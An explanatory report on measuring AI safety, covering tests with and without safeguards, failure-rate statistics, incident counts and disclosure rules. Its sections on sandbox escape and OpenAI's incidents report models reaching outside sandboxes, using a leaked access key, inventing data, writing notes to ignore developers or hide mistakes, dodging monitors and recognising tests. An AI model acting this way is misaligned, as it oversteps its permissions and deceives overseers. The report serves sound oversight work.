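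Developers cannot always get the result before safeguards by testing an earlier copy of the model. If they train a model to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests at the same time, no earlier version without refusals exists, and they have to make a "helpful-only" version specially. Anthropic used one for Opus 5.5 to test how well the model could plan and run a simulated covert influence operation. That version was more capable than Claude Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

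Bowen and colleagues reviewed what developers published and found that OpenAI's system card for o1 gave detailed results both with and without safeguards. Anthropic reported capabilities for a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models without defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 with safeguards but not without them. Meta tested a version of Llama 3.1 for cyber risks "without guardrails", but it still refused some requests. A low score from such a model is ambiguous because the model may have been unable to do the task or may have refused it.

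Anthropic has since come closer to a direct comparison. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Fable is for general use. Mythos is for vetted users and has more permissive safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Running identical tests on both could measure the effect of Fable's extra safeguards, but not of all the safeguards, since Mythos has some too.

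### How one number came about

In a case study summarised in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous chemistry requests. The models tested are now old, but the study is small enough that a reader can follow each step from the choice of questions to the conclusion.

The questions came from WMDP-Chem, a set of about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that is relevant to weapons but mild enough that models hardly ever refuse to answer. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite them as open-ended requests of the kind an attacker might make. They then kept the 39 requests that Llama Guard, a program that classifies text as safe or unsafe, labelled unsafe. GPT-4o was also one of the models tested, and it may have used wording that it was especially likely to answer, though the result can't show whether this happened.

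The model version also matters because developers often update a model without changing its name. Bowen and colleagues, for example, have to specify the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they describe another group's tests of it. A result with no version or date may describe a model that customers can no longer use.

The safeguards were on because outsiders could not get the models without them. In other tests, the developer may switch them off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this as standard for cybersecurity evaluations, which are meant to find out how much the model can do. A failure rate measured without safeguards can look alarming beside one measured with them, even if the two models are equally safe in use.

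A capability test needs enough effort to draw out the model's full ability, with suitable tools, good prompts and several attempts, while a safeguard test needs a determined attacker. The 39 requests were direct, so the 50% measures compliance with plain requests. Bowen and colleagues recommend separately testing how easily an attacker can get round the safeguards. A model that refuses all 39 requests could still comply when given a good jailbreak.

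If the 39 requests are a fair sample of such requests, GPT-4o's 50% compliance rate has a 95% margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way. The other three models complied with 10 to 15%, or roughly four to six requests each, so their true rates could be as high as about 25 to 30%. GPT-4o was clearly more compliant than the others, but the sample is too small to rank the other three. Asking each question many times would reduce the noise in a model's answers, but the test would still cover only the chemistry in those 39 questions.

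Bowen and colleagues graded responses with StrongREJECT, a language-model grader whose judgments about refusal closely match people's. A model can comply and still get the chemistry wrong, so they also measured knowledge, using the original multiple-choice questions. The models rarely refused these, so their accuracy gives a rough lower limit on the knowledge they would show without safeguards. A side experiment supports this use of the questions: when the researchers fine-tuned open-weight Llama 3 models to be helpful-only, the models refused far less and kept their multiple-choice accuracy.

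Last comes the threshold. Bowen and colleagues set limits of 60% accuracy and 20% compliance, and they say that both are arbitrary.

| Model | Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | Compliance with dangerous requests | Conclusion with a 60% accuracy limit | Conclusion with an 80% accuracy limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Offer only through a controlled service; protect the weights | Acceptable |
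| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen safeguards before any release | Acceptable now; strengthen safeguards for later models |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights | Acceptable |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with open weights | Acceptable |

The two OpenAI models had about the same accuracy, so a capability test alone could not have distinguished them. A refusal test alone would have made o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is a good reason to publish both results. The verdicts are much weaker evidence about the models, because moving one arbitrary limit from 60% to 80% changes GPT-4o's verdict from unfit for release to acceptable.

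To interpret a figure like 50%, a reader needs the model version, the state of the safeguards, the number of distinct tasks, the definition of a failure, and some account of how hard the testers tried. The exact wording of the questions can usually stay private, and the threshold matters only when the developer draws a conclusion from it.

### Objections to publishing both

The extra work is a weak objection to repeating automated tests with the safeguards off, since a developer can easily rerun an existing question set. It is a stronger objection for expert red-teaming and for studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers, which take people and time. The Frontier Model Forum describes a staged approach, in which a developer starts with comparisons that take little work and does the more demanding studies only if the comparisons cannot rule out a dangerous capability. Bowen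 and colleagues want refusal tests even for models with no dangerous capability, but these tests are mostly automated.

Some critics would say that one good argument for safety is enough. If a developer shows that a model cannot help with a chemical weapon, it hardly matters whether the model refuses. Bowen and colleagues answer that the results should also help developers and governments prepare for the next model. This is a persuasive reason to collect results both with and without safeguards, but a weaker reason to delay releasing a harmless model until both are ready.

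Publishing the tasks a model completed and the attacks that worked could also help attackers. Published questions may end up in the training data of later models, which makes those models' scores harder to trust. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the questions and hiding the rest. Bowen and colleagues would let a developer publish only whether a model crossed a threshold, if it gave the details to a government institute in confidence. But the public then couldn't tell a model just below the threshold from one far below it. Making the test model also creates a risk, because a helpful-only version of a frontier model is worth stealing.

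Weak testing is harder to deal with. If testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, the result before safeguards is too low. If they attack the safeguards too weakly, the result after safeguards is also too low. Bowen and colleagues accept this and treat both results as lower limits on the danger. But the difference between two lower limits is neither a lower nor an upper limit on how much the safeguards reduce the danger. Suppose a model completes 70% of dangerous tasks without safeguards and 5% with them, an apparent reduction of 65 points. Better attacks might raise the 5% to 40%, and better testing without safeguards might raise the 70% to 90%. The true reduction could therefore be larger or smaller than 65 points, which makes any credit assigned to the developer from this comparison uncertain too.

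Even outside experts often have little time. To assess how much Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research, METR (2026) tested the model's capabilities on five tasks over 10 business days. METR calls the evaluation preliminary and states what access it had, which helps readers judge how thorough the testing was. Publishing results with and without safeguards doesn't fix poor testing, but readers can at least see the weaknesses if the developer also reports the hours spent, the access given and the best attack found.

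The comparison is also designed for misuse, where a person asks for something harmful. It is much less informative about an agent that does something harmful nobody asked for.

### When a test finds no failures

A result of zero failures sounds conclusive, but its value depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model fails in a proportion p of runs and each run is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

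(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

If 300 runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of 300 runs would have no failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. A rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 failures in a million runs, and a widely used agent might do a million runs quickly.

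The bound falls slowly as the number of clean runs grows. With 3,000 clean runs it is about 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 failures per million runs. A developer would need about three million clean runs to rule out a failure rate above one in a million.

These figures also assume that the runs are independent, which they often aren't. A developer might get 300 runs by repeating 30 scenarios ten times each. If the model always behaves the same way within a scenario, the test has only 30 independent observations, and the upper bound is about 9.5%. Even with 300 independent runs, a grader that detects only half of all failures doubles the bound to about 2%.

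Small counts also make comparisons unreliable. Suppose an old model fails three times in 300 runs and a new one never fails in the same number. If both models had the same true failure rate and produced three failures in total, all three would come from the old model about one time in eight by chance. It would be too early to report that the new model had eliminated the failure.

A safeguard's average success rate can be correct and still mislead, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. Once they find a jailbreak that works, they can reuse and share it. A filter that stops 99.9% of a varied set of attacks may therefore stop almost none of the attacks in real use, if everyone uses one that gets through.

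Because failures are rare, developers can test a model in situations designed to make misbehavior more likely. A few hundred runs then produce enough failures to compare models or try out a safeguard, but the resulting rate doesn't estimate how often the model fails in ordinary work.

### Why test runs differ from real use

Any statistical bound applies only to situations like those in the test. Real users give agents longer jobs, unfamiliar tools and contradictory instructions, in proportions that no test designer can know in advance. Anthropic has extended its alignment tests to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledges that the tests still have limits.

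Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test, as Apollo Research found with Astra. Fangcun had the same difficulty with DeepSeek's model, which often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes as one of the limitations of its argument about misalignment.

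Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. In four cases that Anthropic investigated, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Each model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model may attack systems more readily if it believes they aren't real. In a capability test, a model may also deliberately underperform.

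Running more tests of the same kind can't correct these errors, because the extra runs only give a more precise estimate of behaviour under test conditions. Comparing the results with records of real use helps more, although those records also have gaps.

### Attempts by Opus 5.5 to leave a test environment

Anthropic reportedly found that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of adversarial test runs. The figure is second-hand and can't be relied on without the definitions and run counts behind it. It is still a useful example, because readers can easily take a figure like this as more or less alarming than it is.

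The uncertainty depends on the number of runs. If there were 200, 1.5% is three attempts, and the 95% confidence interval is about 0.3% to 4.3%. If there were 2,000, it is 30 attempts, and the interval narrows to about 1% to 2.1%. The definition of an attempt matters at least as much. A grader could count both an agent that checks whether it has an internet connection and one that exploits a software flaw to get out, although these are quite different actions.

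"Adversarial" is also ambiguous. It may mean that someone urged the model to escape, or only that the environment gave it a reason to. Either way, the tests would have been harder than ordinary work, so the figure does not mean that 1.5% of customers' sessions involve an attempted escape. It is not a safe upper limit for ordinary work either, since real users may give the model reasons to escape that the testers didn't think of.

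Later work at Anthropic shows how much the setting matters. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help finish the job. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, more than ten times the rate reported for Opus 5.5. Both figures could be right, because the tests may differ in how easy and how useful it was to get out, and in what counted as doing so.

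In Siren, mitigations reduced how often models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%. They included describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. If the largest reduction applied across the whole range, rates of a fifth to a third would fall to roughly 0.8 to 1.3%. A reader would need results with and without the mitigations to tell whether a rate near 1.5% came from the model or from the protections around it.

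O'Rahilly and Kaviani also distinguish whether a model escapes from what it does afterward. A single escape rate counts a model that fetches a missing file the same as one that steals a password. Recent models that escaped went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier ones.

The 1.5% figure would be most useful for comparing the model with an earlier one that Anthropic had run through the same tests with the same safeguards and grader. It would also show that the behaviour exists, which is enough reason to secure the sandbox. It doesn't measure whether the sandbox holds, because it counts attempts, and a failed attempt is evidence about both the model's propensities and the sandbox.

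### How many releases have any result

All of this assumes that the developer has published safety results. In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm based in California, examined 857 models released by nine large Chinese AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to The Indian Express, the firm found a safety result that it could match to a specific model for 31 of them (3.6%). For nine models (1.1%), the result was available by launch. The firm found no safety disclosure at all for 813. The other 13 presumably had some safety material but no qualifying result.

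SemiAnalysis reviewed model cards, release notes and technical reports. According to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), it counted only numbers or substantive findings on subjects such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities, not general statements that a company tests its models. DeepSeek, for example, says in a public document that it runs safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but nobody can use that statement to judge a particular release.

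The count measures disclosure, so it can't show how much testing the companies did in private. The percentage is also low partly because of how releases were counted. The 857 releases include 116 research models, and SemiAnalysis did not count a result for a main model toward its other sizes and versions. A company that published a thorough report on one model and released it in ten sizes would score one in ten. Companies divide and name their releases differently, and SemiAnalysis warns against using the percentages to rank them on safety. The period also begins in 2021, when few developers published such results.

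The count also does not show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for US developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published system cards or similar documents for some of their major models, but counting every size and minor version would presumably lower their percentages too.

The count doesn't measure quality, so a release can qualify with a single toxicity score and no account of the safeguards or the effort behind the test. SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests of dangerous capabilities that covered cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This narrower finding is more informative about serious risks. It doesn't depend on how a company counts its minor versions, and a developer could overturn it by publishing one adequate report.

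## Counting incidents in training, internal use and public use

Besides running safety tests, developers keep records of what their models did during training, use by employees and public use. In 2026, they began to publish more of the incidents they found in these records. A count of such incidents can rise because the models got worse, people used them more, the developer searched harder, or the developer published more of what it found.

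### Four factors behind a count

The number of incidents that a developer reports for a given period is the product of four quantities:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × detection rate × share disclosed

Exposure might be the number of agent runs, for example. The true rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, including those nobody noticed. The detection rate is the share of these incidents that the developer noticed, and the share disclosed is the fraction of noticed incidents that it reported. The equation is true by definition, as long as every reported incident is genuine.

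The developer can measure exposure from its own logs, unless people run the model from downloaded weights. Outsiders mostly have to guess, since companies tend to treat detailed usage figures as commercial secrets. The developer also knows how many of its detected incidents it disclosed, which outsiders usually don't. Nobody knows the true incident rate. The exact detection rate is also unknown, because calculating it requires knowing how many incidents went unnoticed, but the developer can estimate it.

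Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million runs in a year, with 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, or 200 incidents in total. If the developer detects 20% of them and reports everything it detects, it publishes a count of 40. The next year it halves the true rate and improves its monitoring to detect 80% of incidents. Over another ten million runs there are 100 incidents, and it reports 80. The published count has doubled even though incidents have halved. A competitor that started from the same position and improved nothing would report 40 again and appear twice as safe.

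Publishing the number of runs wouldn't fix this, because the rate of detected incidents still moves in the wrong direction, from 0.4 to 0.8 per 100,000 runs. Nor can a reader estimate how many incidents occurred from knowing that the developer disclosed every incident it detected, without also knowing the detection rate. A count of 40 means 400 incidents if the developer detects a tenth of them, and about 44 if it detects nine-tenths.

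One remedy is to run the new monitor over the old logs, if the developer has kept them. In the example, the better monitor would find about 160 incidents in the first year's logs. The developer could then report a fall from 160 to 80 without knowing the exact detection rate.

A developer that publishes an incident count therefore also needs to publish the exposure, in the same unit as the incidents, and its definition of an incident, with severity levels. It needs to say what detected the incidents, how much of the exposure that method covered, whether the method changed during the period, and what share of incidents it thinks the method catches. It also needs to publish the number of incidents it detected but chose not to describe. That number takes almost no work to produce and gives an attacker very little help.

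### Finding out what a monitor misses

It is hard to estimate a detection rate by having people read runs that the monitor didn't flag, because missed incidents are so rare. In the first year of the example, there are 160 missed incidents in nearly ten million unflagged runs, or about one in 62,500. A team that read 10,000 of those runs at random would have only about a 15% chance of finding one or more. Reviewers can do better by reading more of the runs that look slightly suspicious and weighting the results to correct for that, but they will still miss incidents that look entirely normal.

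Staff can also provoke misbehaviour and measure how often the monitor reacts. This gives a well-defined detection rate, but only for the kinds of misbehaviour that staff thought of.

Another method estimates the total number of incidents by comparing what two detectors find, much as biologists estimate a fish population by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. Suppose the monitor flags 40 incidents and employees separately report 10, 8 of which the monitor also flagged. If the two detectors work independently, the monitor catches about 80% of incidents, so there were about 50 in all. The actual number in the example is 200. An underestimate like this would occur if employees and the monitor tend to notice the same conspicuous cases, which seems likely.

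According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that the monitor for its internal coding agents had flagged every interaction that employees reported through internal channels, along with others they hadn't reported. This is good evidence that the monitor catches misbehaviour employees would notice, but much weaker evidence that it catches well-hidden mistakes, because employees would probably miss those and so not report them.

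Developers have different ways to detect incidents in training, internal use and public use. In training there is no user to complain, but the developer can record everything the model does, including its written reasoning. In internal use, employees can also notice when the model departs from what they asked for. In public use the developer can learn from far more people, but privacy commitments limit what its staff can read. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method for public use, in which reasoning models find and diagnose failures by examining how users respond. The method can find problems that nobody had thought to test for. Presumably it is worse at finding failures that users enjoy, such as flattery, or don't notice, such as a plausible invented figure.

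A combined incident count for training, internal use and public use mixes different detection rates and different kinds of exposure. If a developer moves some monitoring from public use to training, the count could change even if the models stay the same.

### How OpenAI decides what to disclose

The share of incidents disclosed depends on a company's rules for publication, and until recently OpenAI had no systematic ones. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company promised to write some after acknowledging that it had not disclosed its agents' takeover of a dormant German wiki. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI explained that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. If a developer leaves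 out repeats, the number of incidents it publishes reflects how many kinds of failure it has seen and can't be used to estimate how often they happen.

OpenAI announced the new procedure on 16 September 2026 in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, from development through to deployment. Hürriyet Daily News adds that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern.

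Any employee may flag a suspected case. The safety and alignment teams then review it. As Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* explains, they assess what happened, what remains unknown, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to disclose it publicly. They put each case on one of three tracks:

- "Ready for disclosure" is for cases that need little further investigation. OpenAI aims to publish these within six business days.
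- "Minor investigation" is for cases that need more technical review first, with a target of 12 business days.
- "Larger investigation" is for complex cases, particularly those that involve third parties. OpenAI has set no fixed timetable for these.

OpenAI may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, but security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations can delay the details. If reviewers overrule an employee who thinks the company should disclose an incident, the employee can take the matter to senior leadership, Fried and Sabin report.

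The deadlines are shortest for the simplest cases. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track. The delay is reasonable because the victim has to be told first and a premature report could reveal an unfixed weakness. But it also means that the reports published at any given time will probably understate how serious recent incidents have been.

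The procedure is also voluntary and internal. OpenAI says it favours transparency when the significance of an incident is uncertain, but the framework doesn't oblige it to publish every unusual output, and final appeals go to the company's own leadership. OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. It is also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. In the meantime, it could show what share of cases it discloses by publishing how many employees flagged, how many went on each track, and how many the reviewers closed without a report.

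### The first six cases

OpenAI released six reports with the procedure, all about training or evaluation. Two concern the notes that a model writes to itself to continue a long task. An unreleased model related to GPT-6 Astra wrote notes with instructions to ignore messages from developers. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes with instructions to hide mistakes and invent missing data, and instances of the model often followed the notes about hiding mistakes.

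In a third case, a model looking for earnings figures for a California county used an access key it had found exposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In the other cases, models sent files and messages where they shouldn't have. Models uploaded material to public websites to get a citation or an image search. They used an internal software repository to swap requests and answers between training samples that were meant to be separate. A group of agents told to use only local files shared a workbook through public hosting services.

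OpenAI warned that the reports describe individual instances and are not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. It also called them an initial set that doesn't cover all known cases or the full range of severity. The six cases are therefore neither a full count of incidents nor a representative sample.

Two of the reports do contain numbers, and they show why a count needs a denominator. OpenAI found 27 of the Astra-family notes, which one of its researchers, quoted by Forlini, called relatively infrequent. That may be right, but 27 could be a large or a tiny share of the notes the model wrote. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the pattern appeared in roughly 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries and in a much smaller share of Astra's, which lets readers compare the models.

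Even the 2% should be read carefully, because it is a share of summaries and a long task can produce many. If each task produced ten summaries, and each summary had an independent 2% chance of containing such a note, about 18% of tasks would have at least one. If the notes were clustered in a few tasks, the share of tasks affected would be much lower.

OpenAI says the reports cover behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, yet the earliest case is from October 2025, nearly a year before publication. The company may have noticed it only later. A developer that keeps searching its old records will keep adding incidents to past periods, so the most recent period will tend to look better than it was. Reports should give both the date each incident happened and the date it was detected.

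### Tens of thousands of possible cases

Ten days after OpenAI published its six reports, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The figure comes from unnamed sources and is for times in recent months when a model took steps that "outside evaluators would consider problematic". That definition is much looser than either company would use for a formal incident report.

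The cases include models getting round guardrails, escaping sandboxes, hijacking websites, setting up message boards and trying to avoid monitors. Some happened in real use and some in internal testing, including tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most cases had caused no known real-world harm. Mills does not break the total down by company, setting or severity.

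Her explanation for the size of the number is that developers carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour adds up. She gives the 1.5% figure for Claude Opus 5.5 as an example. At that rate, a developer would need about 670,000 runs to produce 10,000 cases, and over three million to produce 50,000. So her explanation works if there were a great many runs or if other tests had much higher rates.

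The Russian technology site iXBT, in *OpenAI и Anthropic расследуют уже десятки тысяч инцидентов с поведением ИИ-моделей* (2026), describes a simulation in which Opus 5.5 received credentials that seemed to give access to a public software registry. The model took potentially harmful actions in about half of the runs, although it suspected a test in a third of cases. At that rate, 20,000 runs would produce about 10,000 cases of potentially harmful actions.

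A total that includes incidents from tests is a seriously flawed measure of safety, because the developer chooses how much to test the model and under what conditions. The developer could double the count by running its harshest simulation twice as often, or cut it by dropping that simulation, without changing the model. Reporting a separate rate for each test avoids this problem.

Severity varies just as widely. The 1.5% came from tests without the usual safeguards, in which the model had to leave the sandbox to complete the task. Anthropic rated all of those cases as low severity. In each, the model crossed a weak boundary, changed nothing, stopped, and reported what it had done. An investigator could count these cases together with one in which an agent broke into a government website.

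It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Late that September, it emerged that OpenAI agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. That could be one incident, or 53, or one for each agent involved. Such differences in counting help explain how, in the same autumn, OpenAI could publish six reports, California could cite 80 incidents in its lawsuit against the company, and reporters could hear of tens of thousands, without anyone lying.

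The count alone can't support Mills's conclusion that the problem is orders of magnitude more complex than the public knows, because anyone could have predicted thousands of cases by multiplying a published rate like 1.5% by a plausible number of runs. The number of cases that arose outside tests, and the severity of each, would be new information.

### Rates from real use

Developers publish some figures from real use. Besides figures from monitoring its coding agents, OpenAI publishes counts of its reports about child sexual abuse material. Its October 2025 post *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* gave estimates of mental distress among ChatGPT users. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gives the number of accounts it has banned. The figures differ a good deal in their numerators and denominators.

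| Figure | Numerator | Denominator | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal coding agents, 2026 | About 1,000 conversations with moderate-severity alerts, many from red-teaming; no real ones at the highest severity | Tens of millions of agent runs over five months | Automated monitor, then staff review |
| OpenAI, mental distress, October 2025 | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.07%), or explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (0.15%) | Users active in a given week | Analysis of conversations, using definitions written with clinicians |
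| Anthropic, banned accounts, July to December 2025 | About 1.45 million accounts | None given | Automated systems and staff review |
| OpenAI, child-safety reports, first half of 2025 | 75,027 reports to the US clearing house for such material | None given | Matching against known material, classifiers and staff review |

The coding-agent figures come closest to an incident rate for a model. If there were 20 million runs, 1,000 alerts would be 5 per 100,000 runs. OpenAI's own red-teamers set off many of the alerts, so the rate of genuine misbehaviour that the monitor detected at that severity must be lower. The absence of any real alert at the highest level is harder to interpret, because OpenAI reserves that level for behaviour such as coherent scheming, and a scheming model would try not to set off the monitor.

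The distress figures measure the condition of users and don't show how well the model responded. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The share over a whole year would be higher, because different people go through a crisis in different weeks. OpenAI also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the responses that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80%, depending on the subject. That estimate comes much closer to measuring the company's own work, but a percentage reduction doesn't show how many bad responses remain.

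False alarms are a bigger difficulty with conditions this rare. The share of users that a detector flags is:

flagged share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

If the true share of affected users is 0.07%, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand other users will flag about 0.16% of all users. That is more than double the true share, and roughly three in five of the flagged users are false alarms, because unaffected users are so much more numerous. OpenAI acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change its numbers significantly. The same arithmetic applies to agents, where the true rate may be even lower, so a developer that publishes raw alerts should also publish what share of them turned out to be real.

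Counts of banned accounts mostly measure enforcement. A single spammer can lose thousands of accounts. In the first quarter of 2019, Facebook disabled about 2.2 billion fake accounts, nearly as many as it had monthly users, while estimating that about 5% of its active accounts were fake. Anthropic also reports appeals. It received about 52,000 for the same six months and upheld about 1,700, which is 3% of appeals and about 0.1% of bans. Neither percentage measures how often bans were mistaken, because many people who lose an account never appeal.

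The child-safety reports show how much a count can change when several factors change together. OpenAI made 947 such reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, a 79-fold increase. In August 2025 the head of ChatGPT said weekly users had grown about fourfold over the previous year. If exposure grew in line with users, a roughly 20-fold increase is left to explain. OpenAI pointed to new places in its products where people could upload images, which would raise the number of offending files per user, and to more capacity for reviewing and acting on reports, which would raise detection and reporting. Outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed, so they don't know whether abuse per user rose a great deal or hardly at all.

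### Prevalence on social media

Social media companies had the same problem some years earlier. They used to publish mainly the number of posts they removed, which rose both when users behaved worse and when moderation improved. Facebook and YouTube now also publish a measure of prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

To estimate prevalence, the company takes a random sample of views and has reviewers judge what each viewer saw, whether or not a filter had flagged it, so the estimate doesn't depend on the filters' detection rate. When the filters improve, they remove more bad content before people see it, and prevalence falls. Facebook's first published figure for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 to 11 views in every 10,000. YouTube's figure for all violations of its rules was 16 to 18 views in every 10,000 in the last quarter of that year, down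 by more than 70% since 2017.

Facebook's other statistics show why the random sample matters. In late 2020 the company reported that it had found about 95% of the hate speech it removed before any user complained. In 2021 the whistleblower Frances Haugen released internal documents in which staff estimated that Facebook acted on 3 to 5% of the hate speech on the site. Both figures can be right, because the first is a share of the posts Facebook removed and the second is a share of all hateful posts, including those nobody caught. A reader could easily mistake the first for a detection rate, and could just as easily make the same mistake if an AI developer reported how many of its known incidents its own monitor had found first.

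Each company measures prevalence against its own rules, so a stricter company can have a higher figure, and a change in the rules can make a company's earlier and later figures incomparable. The reviewers work for the company or its contractors, and they make mistakes.

The method would take AI developers more work. Estimating a rate to within about 20% either way requires a sample with roughly 100 incidents. At Facebook's rate for hate speech, that takes about 100,000 views. At 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, it takes five million runs, and a person may need an hour to follow what an agent did in one of them. A language model could do most of the reading, with people checking a subset, but then false alarms would again be a problem.

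Privacy is the other obstacle. Conversations with a chatbot are private, whereas a Facebook post usually already has an audience, and some business customers' contracts bar the developer from keeping their data at all. Training runs and employees' work raise fewer privacy problems. OpenAI already monitors all internal use of Codex, and its staff can read those sessions without asking a customer, so publishing a prevalence estimate for internal use would be a reasonable first step.

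## Measures of how the company itself works

A developer controls its safety spending, staffing and approval rules more directly than it controls how its models behave. Outsiders ask about these because they reflect the developer's own choices, though a measure can be useful even if the developer doesn't fully control it. Outsiders also have few other ways to learn what happens inside the company. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

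Measures of conduct track effort, which may not produce safety. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every risky action by its AI agents, and one employee gets 500 requests in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than a minute for each. The company could truthfully report 100% human approval even if the employee missed almost every harmful action.

### Fourteen proposed metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking AI systems' growing share of AI research and development (R&D). The metrics are meant to show how far this automation has gone, whether it speeds up dangerous capabilities more than safety research, and whether people can still oversee the work. The paper's main concern about oversight is the gap between how much the work needs and how much it gets. A company may have the staff and tools for proper oversight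 and still not use them.

The table groups the metrics by what they mainly track, though several serve more than one purpose. The ratings are Chan and colleagues' own.

| Mainly tracks | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | AI scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Extent of automation | Trials comparing AI, human and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
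| Extent of automation | Staff reports of AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| Extent of automation | AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| Extent of automation | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Extent of automation | Split of computing power between activities | Moderate to high | High |
| Extent of automation | Computing costs as a share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
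| Pace of AI progress | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Capacity for oversight | Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Capacity for oversight | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Oversight achieved | Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
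| Oversight needed | Tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| Oversight needed | Attempts by AI to subvert real research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Oversight needed | Lists of actions AI may take, with the approval each requires | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Only AI test scores and staff surveys are rated simply "low" for sensitivity, so companies have the least reason to withhold them. But test scores measure the model rather than the company, and surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had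 made them 19% slower.

Many of the metrics only record automation that has already happened, and they can miss the change that matters most. If AI did every part of the research except choosing its direction, the metrics would be high, but the people making that choice might still limit progress. Automating this last step could then speed up progress greatly while barely changing the metrics.

### Review, time and computing power

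In an oversight effectiveness retrospective, a company examines a random sample of past AI-generated outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments. For each one, it records whether and how a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, what defects emerged, how serious they were and when someone found them. It then reports the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

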